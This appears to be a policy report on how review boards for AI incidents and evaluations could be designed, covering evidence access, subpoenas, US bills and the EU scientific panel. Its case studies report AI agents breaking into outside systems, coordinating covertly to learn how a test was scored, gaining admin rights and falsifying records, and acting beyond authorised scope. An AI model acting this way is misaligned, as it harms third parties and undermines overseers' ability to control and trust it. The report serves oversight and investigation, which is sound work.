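# Expert Bodies for Reviewing AI Incidents and Evaluations: How They Can Be Designed

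## What an expert review body for AI does

An expert review body for artificial intelligence (AI) is a group of specialists who examine an AI incident or evaluation and record a conclusion about it. They are not part of the team whose work they judge, although some may work for the same company. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the scope its operator had authorised. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some review bodies are *standing panels*, whose members take up their posts before a case arises, and others are *ad hoc panels*, which a company or government sets up for one case. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had similar bodies for decades. AI has only a few, and most are too new to have a track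 record.

The question of who should do this work became urgent in 2026. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, within about six months, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers broke into outside computer systems, often during tests. In some cases the developer found out only weeks or months later.

### The two tasks

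One task is to find out why an incident happened. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The test called for a practice copy of the form. The department reported no damage to its systems and processed none of the applications, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An investigator would still need to establish why the model went to the live site, what the people who set up the test had assumed, and why the filings in May did not lead anyone to prevent more in August.

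The other task is to judge whether an evaluation supports a decision. Suppose a developer plans to release a model and reports that it failed almost every task in a test of whether it could help someone build biological weapons. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts, or chosen tasks that had little to do with what a real attacker would need. A *sign-off* is the reviewers' recorded judgement of whether the evaluation supports the decision. Reviewers judge the evidence, so they can be right to withhold approval from a model that later turns out to be harmless.

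Reviewers always start after an incident has happened, and the delay depends on when somebody notices it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026; the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, learned in August that in June its agents had breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency, according to Johnson (2026) in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. In that time logs can disappear, and people forget why they set up a test the way they did. Reviewers therefore need to secure the evidence quickly, but they can take months to work out the cause without much loss, provided the developer has stopped whatever was going wrong.

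An evaluation review comes before the decision to release a model, and the planned release date is its deadline. Reviewers who ask for another round of tests delay a product that the developer is ready to sell. The American AI Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That leaves little time to design new tests, so reviewers would probably rely heavily on those the developer had already run.

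The evidence also differs. The developer holds most of what an incident investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser. Investigators would also want the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such material because it is sensitive and developers contribute voluntarily.

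Ezell and colleagues tie each kind of evidence to a kind of cause. System factors arise during development, from the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an ambiguous task or a web page containing malicious text. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and are the most immediate causes of the incident. If an agent reads a malicious web page and then sends a user's private data to a stranger, poor screening of inputs is a system factor and the page is a contextual one, and each would need a different fix. An investigator with only the agent's final output could not tell how much either contributed.

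Unlike an incident, an evaluation is an experiment, so reviewers can ask for it to be repeated with better tools or harder tasks. But they may overlook tests that nobody thought to run, since no record of them exists.

Mistakes in the two tasks also have different consequences. An investigator who names the wrong cause leads people to repair the wrong thing and leaves the fault in place. This mistake is easy to make. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes, each apparently beneficial, may have produced the flattery in combination. An inquiry that stopped at the first suspicious change could easily have missed this. Investigators can reopen a finding when new evidence turns up, but the effects of a mistaken sign-off may reach every user of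 a model within days. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall the copies. Refusing a safe model also does harm, because it loses revenue and delays benefits. That harm is harder to detect because nobody sees how the release would have gone.

Definitions of "incident" differ, and the choice among them determines which cases a review body sees. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition Ezell and colleagues use, requires actual harm, for instance to health, critical infrastructure, rights or property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". Hoefer explains that three US agencies, in voluntary guidance of October 2026, define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions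 that compromise the limits its operator had set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The visa applications look like a control incident under the US definition and are probably no more than a hazard under the OECD's. The agencies also exclude events whose primary cause is an adversary directing the agent, so reviewers may have to do much of the investigation before they know whether a case falls within their remit.

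### Investigating, advising, certifying and deciding

*Investigating* means establishing what happened and why. One precedent is the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which a 2021 executive order created to investigate complex cybersecurity failures and turn the lessons into recommendations, according to DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). *Advising* means telling someone what to do but leaving them free to do otherwise.

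*Certifying* means declaring that something meets a written standard, so that others can rely on it without repeating the tests. They must have reason to trust the certifier. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, held a workshop on this requirement and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A sign-off is close to a certificate if the developer committed to a clear threshold before testing began, and closer to advice if not.

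*Deciding* means permitting, forbidding or penalising, whether or not the developer agrees. A decision can rest on the same technical work as advice. An executive order of June 2026 directs US agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Under the American AI Security Act, a similar review would have the force of a decision, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. MeriTalk notes one large exception, which is that the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

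One body can combine these functions as long as it would never have to review its own conclusions. Investigating and advising fit together well because recommendations about prevention follow from findings about cause. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology policy, has argued for an independent board that does both, citing the investigative boards of the transport sector. Two US bills from autumn 2026 would create a body to investigate cyber incidents involving AI. One is from Senator Ed Markey, and the other is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Under both bills, the investigators would take no part in enforcement and make no findings of liability.

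One practical reason to keep investigators separate from enforcement is that engineers will say less if they expect their answers to turn up in a lawsuit. A candid account of an incident covers what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that it could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Separation removes only part of this worry, since courts can still use a published report as evidence unless the law forbids it.

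Even investigating and advising can conflict. If a developer adopts a safeguard on a board's advice and the safeguard later fails, the board has to investigate its own recommendation. The members who wrote that recommendation can withdraw from the case, which is called *recusal*.

Certifying and investigating are a much worse combination, because the body may have to investigate its own decisions. If it approves a model in March and investigates the model's misconduct in June, it may find that the tests were inadequate and that its own reviewers should have noticed. This is a particular problem for AI because so many of the 2026 incidents took place during tests, and a panel that had approved the arrangements for a test could have to investigate what happened in it. A body that decides on releases or writes the tests has the same difficulty. A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure Artificial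 Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would create an AI Risk Board to develop a process for evaluating dangerous capabilities. That board would be poorly placed to investigate an incident involving a model that had passed through its process.

The same body can certify and decide, because its decision relies on the certificate and does not review it. Any appeal then has to go to another body. An organisation with few experts may still have to take on incompatible functions. It can assign them to different people, so that nobody investigates a model they approved. Those people still share an employer with a reputation to protect, so a separate body is safer for a serious incident.

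### Why the developer or the regulator may not be enough

A developer usually knows its model better than anyone else. Its staff trained the model, hold the logs and can often rerun a failed task the same day. They also have a financial and legal interest in what an investigation finds. Johnson writes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely control the investigation and public reporting of their own incidents. They also set the scope, terms and time frames for outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, so Markey's description of companies as having "little incentive to disclose their failures" is too sweeping. But a company that reports voluntarily also chooses how much to disclose, and an honest inquiry may find that its own choices contributed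 to the incident. Johnson notes that METR and others attribute the 2026 incidents partly to safeguards that companies had deliberately lowered for testing. The people who chose to lower them are badly placed to judge whether that choice was reasonable.

A regulator has the authority that outside evaluators lack. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Thirty-six well-chosen specialists could do a lot, but they would be spread thinly across cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, with several developers to watch at once. The EU has given the office a panel of independent scientists.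 The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they have already contributed questions to the office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Legislators are also seeking their own expertise. A new caucus in the US House of Representatives plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These contacts may give a quick first account of an incident, but they have no duty to hand over logs.

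Some people doubt that AI needs new institutions. At a congressional hearing in December 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, traced the incidents to human decisions about how to design and supervise the tests, and argued that existing law can require operators to take reasonable care. This is a good argument about responsibility, but a court or an agency would still need experts to tell it what reasonable care means in testing an advanced agent. Criminal law has a further gap because the main US statute on computer intrusion requires specific intent, and in many of the reported cases Johnson found no human who had explicitly asked for a break-in. Representative Eric Burlison warned at the same hearing that regulations that take two or three years to write may be out of date when they arrive, but this applies more to detailed rules than to a body that judges cases one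 at a time.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has an interest in making this argument because he is promoting a bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dismiss when a test involves classified knowledge of weapons.

### Who reviews AI in late 2026

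Almost no existing or proposed reviewer could issue conclusions that bind a developer. Company committees come closest, but the company wrote their rules and can change them. Some outside evaluators are *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

| Reviewer | Task | Do its conclusions bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety committees | Judge whether the company's tests and safeguards justify a release | Only within the company, as far as its own rules provide |
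| Outside evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research | Test models and examine incidents on terms agreed with the developer | No |
| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Test advanced models, mostly by agreement with the developer | No |
| EU Scientific Panel | Advises the AI Office and alerts it to systemic risks | No; the AI Office takes the enforcement decisions |
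| Proposed US investigation boards (Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act) | Would examine serious cyber incidents, including those involving AI | No |
| Proposed US AI Risk Board | Would develop an evaluation process and best practices | No |

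## Powers to open an inquiry, obtain evidence and get an answer

To explain an incident, investigators need permission to start, evidence that has been preserved, and access to it from whoever holds it. Somebody then has to act on their recommendations. AI developers now control nearly all of this. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an improvised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate and set the terms, which determined how much they could learn. Two bills in the US Congress would create a public board for such cases, but the bills would give it rather different powers.

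### How an inquiry starts

Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the attack, OpenAI said in a statement reported by CFO Dive, a business news site. Working out who was behind it took longer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A victim in that position does not know which company to ask for evidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research organisation on AI policy, therefore recommends, among other things, more reliable attribution, which would let people trace an agent's actions to whoever was running it.

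Even when a developer knows what happened, the right people may not hear of it. Johnson reported that, according to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI did not tell him about the June breach of a government statistics portal until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

Existing legal duties to report did not trigger an inquiry after the Hugging Face attack, although such duties normally would. GovAI notes that California officials judged the attack to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation after a notification, or require developers to share lessons routinely with one another. An outside inquiry took place only because OpenAI agreed to it.

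GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that occur during training, evaluation or a developer's internal use of a model. Covering incidents before release probably matters more than covering near misses, given how many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. Some earlier proposals would have left test incidents out. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, like civil nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research. It calls for a legally mandated incident regime, but one that applies after deployment and so could easily miss a break-in during an internal test.

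Near misses are worth investigating because they often reveal a fault before it does any damage, but there are many of them. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, and METR thinks a full investigation of a single incident could take weeks or months. GovAI proposes requiring reports widely and reserving independent investigation for incidents and near misses that are serious enough. Seriousness is harder to judge when there is no damage to measure. A sensible test would be to ask what would have happened if the last remaining safeguard had failed. That test would justify investigating an agent that gained control of a hospital's network and then ran out of time, but probably not one that invented a test result.

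Compulsory reports are only one source of cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and lists seven design choices, including how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. CSET favours combining mandatory reports from companies the law names, a voluntary channel for incidents outside the mandate, and a simple form for the public. The voluntary channel could be particularly useful for a developer's staff, who may know about an event the company has classed as too minor to report.

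### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face inquiry had no legal powers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening, for a planned two days. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in the middle of the month, and they published on 26 August. They took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, and they valued that use at roughly $400,000.

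OpenAI chose the period that the inquiry would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether they were in use or only under test
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned about it
- whether they tried to conceal it
- whether they collaborated
- whether the design of the test contributed, a question that OpenAI asked for

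Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. Nearly all the permitted questions concerned what the agents did, while most of the excluded ones concerned what OpenAI did, so the investigators could learn a good deal about the immediate causes of the attack but very little about the system factors behind it, such as training.

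The published report would have been much weaker if OpenAI had not decided to extend the inquiry beyond the planned two days. On the first two visits the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196, many of them new, after searching for any agent that had used the main message board. Until then the investigators had mistaken one agent's name for that of a project phase. To check whether the larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there.

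The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not put the same model in the same situation and change one condition at a time, which is the most direct way to find out what triggered the behaviour. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for datasets. They also relied on OpenAI's word for some facts, including that no critical step took place between 26 June and 6 July.

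Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and those agents produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an act was plainly malicious, and another agent reviewing the same act suggested that the first had been too harsh. The team noticed no outright lying but could not rule it out. A model from another developer would be an obvious check in future inquiries, ideally one that investigators can run on a closed network to keep the transcripts confidential.

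OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld some quantities and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others. They say at the start of the report that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls during the editing, but they stand by their substantive claims.

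Critics thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Some did not consider the inquiry independent at all, because OpenAI could cut the text and could decline to invite METR back. GovAI more mildly says that voluntary investigations such as this one produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

Wijk and colleagues offer a partial reply in the report. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, let them question nine of its researchers, and supplied more data when they said theirs was incomplete. By their last visit, it had also raised their usage limit on its model to ten times what it was at the first. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's conduct, but it does not answer the objection about control, because the next developer can refuse everything that OpenAI granted.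 The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, and it revised the early account that they were mainly after the test's answers. It provides no evidence on whether OpenAI's repairs will work.

### What investigators need, and what developers keep

Shortly before the inquiry, METR had described what a full investigation would require. According to The Decoder's summary, outside researchers should be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and run automated searches over the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred in training. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Ezell and colleagues also ask for system documentation and information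 about the agent's tools. The Hugging Face team had some of this access and information.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the Hugging Face team had |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs and transcripts | The order of events and the agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| System documentation | What the developer told the model to do, and which safeguards were on | The agents' instructions and explanations from staff |
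| Information about tools | What the agent could reach, and with what permissions | Records from the internal software repository that hosted the message board |
| Staff interviews | What the people in charge knew and assumed | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training records | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Nothing; the question was out of scope |
| A working copy of the model | Whether the behaviour recurs when conditions change | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |

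Powers to obtain evidence do not help if the evidence no longer exists. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the compromised repository with a fresh copy. OpenAI says this erased every message that agents had left there. The replacement was a reasonable repair, but it left the investigators with only one transcript from before that date. The messages about the attack survived until OpenAI copied them on 20 July. By then, agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers that stored them, so the investigators could not rule out that some entries had changed, although they thought this unlikely. They also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. The falsifications they found were all small and easy to spot.

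These gaps suggest that a duty to keep evidence has to start before anyone has recognised an incident. GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers to keep the records that an investigation needs, according to CFO Dive. A good rule would at least cover a copy of the logs that agents cannot alter, the exact version of the model, and a timestamp for each action. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover timestamps for every action, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI did retrieve.

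Keeping everything indefinitely would be expensive, and when an incident involves the public, the logs may contain users' private conversations. A fixed storage period, extended automatically when an incident is reported, would limit both problems. It would have to last several months, since OpenAI didn't learn of the June breach in Australia until August. The model itself also needs to be preserved. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators lose some of their best evidence if nobody can run it again. Keeping a copy on an isolated machine that only the investigating team can use would let them run it, with less risk than general access.

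Investigators may be unable to get evidence even when it has been preserved. Experts disagree about whether cyber investigators should have the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or give testimony. At a Senate hearing in January 2024 on the Cyber Safety Review Board, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, called the subpoena "a basic and useful mechanism" for complex incidents in which a company has profits to protect, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Another witness opposed giving investigators this power. The usual worry is that a company facing a subpoena will communicate only through its lawyers and stop helping informally.

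This worry has some merit, because most of the help OpenAI gave was informal. Its staff explained how they had assembled the datasets, ran new searches and adjusted the technical limits on the team's work. A subpoena can obtain an existing document, but it is poorly suited to getting that kind of help from engineers. The best arrangement is probably for the board to have subpoena power but rarely use it, since the power's existence changes what a developer risks by refusing. A statute for AI would also need to grant a right to run the model, which an ordinary demand for documents may not cover.

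### Two bills for an American investigation board

Senator Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. That bill would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend US networks.

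| Provision | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent federal body that coordinates with the Secretary of Commerce | Board inside CISA |
| Members | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, for five-year terms; at most three from one party | The bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Cases | Major cyber incidents, near misses, weaknesses across a sector or supply chain, and failures of regulatory oversight | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI or cyber terrorism |
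| Opening a case | No voting rule reported | Majority vote, with published selection criteria |
| Obtaining evidence | Subpoena | Rules on access to information; no subpoena power reported |
| Result | Public findings and recommendations | Findings on causes, and recommendations; regular oversight by Congress |
| Enforcement and liability | None | None |

The subpoena is the most important difference. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes it as a way to get a fuller account of the technical, organisational and systemic causes of an incident. The Hugging Face team had no permission to examine the last two. Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of the ROOT CAUSE Act mentions rules on access to information and on the protection of sensitive material. If those rules do not compel anyone to provide information, the board would be in much the same position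 as METR, despite its official status.

A board inside CISA could draw on the agency's staff and its knowledge of earlier intrusions, but it would be in an awkward position if an incident exposed a failure by CISA. Markey's board would be explicitly required to examine breakdowns in regulatory oversight, and its independence from the agencies would make such findings easier to believe. It would also have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts.

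ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a majority of the ROOT CAUSE board would have to vote to open an investigation, using published criteria. The vote would stop one member from pursuing a personal campaign, and the criteria would let outsiders see when the board had passed over a case that qualified. But a majority could also block an embarrassing investigation. Allowing a minority to open a short preliminary inquiry, with a majority needed to continue, would reduce that risk with little extra work.

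It is unclear whether Markey's board could have investigated the Hugging Face attack. Johnson says the board would cover agent-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is a private company. ExecutiveGov describes a slightly wider remit that includes other systems, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". On the narrower reading, the board might have had to treat the attack as evidence of a weakness in the AI supply chain, since it could also investigate such weaknesses. Both bills cover only cyber incidents, so a different body would have to investigate a model that flattered its users into bad decisions or helped somebody make a poison.

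Markey's bill appears to go further on near misses than the ROOT CAUSE Act. The board would investigate "narrowly averted" hacks and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them. GovAI wants such reports to be mandatory. Anonymity also gives less protection in AI than in aviation, where a report could have come from any of thousands of crews. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a reader who knows the field could often guess which company a report describes.

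By early December 2026 neither bill appears to have moved beyond introduction. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so a sponsor would have to reintroduce them. After the November elections, Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Johnson reported that at a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that agencies were not enforcing existing laws. The ROOT CAUSE Act has a sponsor from each party, which may help its chances, and its lack of enforcement powers gives opponents of regulation less to object to.

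### Getting an answer to the recommendations

Both bills would keep the board from assigning blame or making rules, so that engineers can speak freely and investigators never have to judge rules they wrote. The separation also lets investigators identify causes without considering what a remedy would cost. A regulator has to weigh the cost of a new rule against its benefit, so people who both investigate and regulate may be tempted to prefer a cause that is cheap to fix.

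The drawback of recommendations is that recipients can ignore them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which uses groups of specialists to investigate transport accidents, cannot order an airline, a manufacturer or a regulator to do anything, but by its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. US law has probably helped by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. The adoption figure overstates the NTSB's influence a little, because a change to a training manual counts as much as new equipment in thousands of aircraft, and changes made many years late still count.

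Safety recommendations can go unadopted for many years. Since 2008 the NTSB has called on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, to require receivers that show pilots the position of nearby aircraft. From 2020 the FAA required aircraft in most busy airspace to broadcast their position, but it did not require the receivers. It still did not require them in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. The NTSB had repeated its recommendation many times but could not compel the FAA to act on it. The FAA also has to justify the cost of its rules to aircraft owners.

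AI recommendations might be adopted faster, because a developer can change its test environment in days, whereas fitting equipment to a fleet takes years. A 17-year delay would make a recommendation about AI worthless, since the systems it concerned would be long gone. But a regulator can turn the NTSB's advice into a rule for the whole industry, and no US agency has that role for advanced AI. The two proposed boards would mostly address their recommendations to the companies themselves, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ExecutiveGov mentions any duty on a company to reply. Congress's regular reviews of the ROOT CAUSE board would put some pressure on companies, but only when members took an interest.

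GovAI proposes a power between advice and an order. Developers would have to produce a plan to fix the failures that an investigation found, somebody would check that they had carried it out, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. The Hugging Face inquiry had no equivalent. Its scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs, so the investigators had nothing to follow up, and no other developer had to read their report.

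The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would go much further. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to obey. CFO Dive adds that they would also have to carry out mitigation measures that the government directs.

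The danger is that a regulator will issue an order before anyone understands the cause. OpenAI itself needed time to work out why GPT-4o had become so flattering, and an agency in a hurry could have made it change the wrong thing. This objection is much weaker against an order to stop, because a regulator does not need to know why a model is breaking into other companies' computers to insist that the developer switch it off. An order to redesign the model or its safeguards depends on the cause, so it should normally wait for the investigators' findings.

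The power to give orders may also make developers less willing to report. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies from some consequences if they report early and candidly. The protection would need limits, or a reckless developer could escape responsibility by filing a prompt report. Safe harbor could reasonably cover the content of the report while leaving a regulator free to act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

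An investigation board does not need the power to give orders if another body has it. A law could give a developer 30 days to accept a recommendation, propose another fix or refuse with reasons, and the board could publish the reply. Refusals on serious matters would go to a regulator, which could order the change after hearing both sides.

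## How standing panels are appointed, sized and protected

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack took on the job after it happened. A standing panel is already in place when an incident occurs, so nobody has to find experts and check them for conflicts of interest while evidence disappears. Because members are appointed before a case arises, nobody can choose them for their likely view of it. Members who work on several cases can also recognise a fault they have already seen at another company.

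That last advantage is the most dependable, because a panel that already exists does not always act quickly. METR and Redwood's ad hoc team started work 16 days after the last events it examined. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its assessment on 21 September, ten weeks after those events. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes that assessment as an advance, unedited version. The EU's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, nearly three months after the attack. This comparison is rough, because the three groups did different work and only the ad hoc team spent days reading OpenAI's transcripts. But OpenAI had invited that team in, and neither standing panel had a right to enter the company.

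Standing panels also cost more to maintain because somebody has to run a secretariat between cases. Members may grow too comfortable with company staff they meet repeatedly. Their expertise is also fixed in advance, so a panel recruited to study cyberattacks may be of little use when an AI agent disrupts a financial market. The European Commission avoids this problem in its panel on child online safety, which has no permanent membership and can invite different specialists to each meeting, according to the Commission's *Second meeting of Special Panel to advise President von der Leyen*. This is a sensible way to collect opinions, but it would be risky for an investigation, since whoever sends the invitations could choose experts to suit the case.

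### Sixty experts for the EU

The EU's Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules and caps it at 60 members. The Commission decides the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It chose the full 60 for the first term.

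The European Commission took almost a year to recruit its scientific panel. Applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, and the members were announced on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). If a government starts recruiting this way after a serious incident, the logs will be gone long before the panel is appointed. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from testing models to measuring the computing power used to train them.

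The panel should also include one to three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area. The minimum of one applies only if a country has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to the quotas before the Commission made its choice. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert in such a young field. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and look for specialists who had tested advanced models themselves, because earlier European expert groups full of AI generalists had produced mixed results.

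The European Commission's list of members shows that it kept to the quotas. All 27 EU countries have at least one national on the panel, as do Iceland and Norway, and seven countries have the maximum of three. Together, these 29 countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum, and the other 11 members come from elsewhere. The quotas did not exclude the people Zenner had in mind, as Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, is a member. The list does not show whether better candidates from large countries were passed over.

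Sixty people are too many to examine a set of test results together, and the regulation does not require them to. For each task, the Commission can appoint a member to lead the work and draft the opinion (the *rapporteur*) and two contributors. The rest mainly serve as a pool of expertise, although they also vote. Applicants who qualified but did not get a seat go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves. Using that list to bring in missing expertise for a single case would be an easy improvement.

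Members serve renewable 24-month terms. During that time they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also declare their interests, including any relevant interests of close family, and the secretariat publishes the declarations.

These rules protect the panel from AI companies much better than from the Commission. The Commission appoints the members and, on the panel's recommendation, the chair and vice-chair. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and the panel cannot adopt its rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement. One panel member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, has also become Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement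 of AI Act transparency rules*.

By law, members must not take instructions from anyone, but rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member who works on a warning the office did not request can claim travel expenses at most.

### Sending an alert or asking for documents
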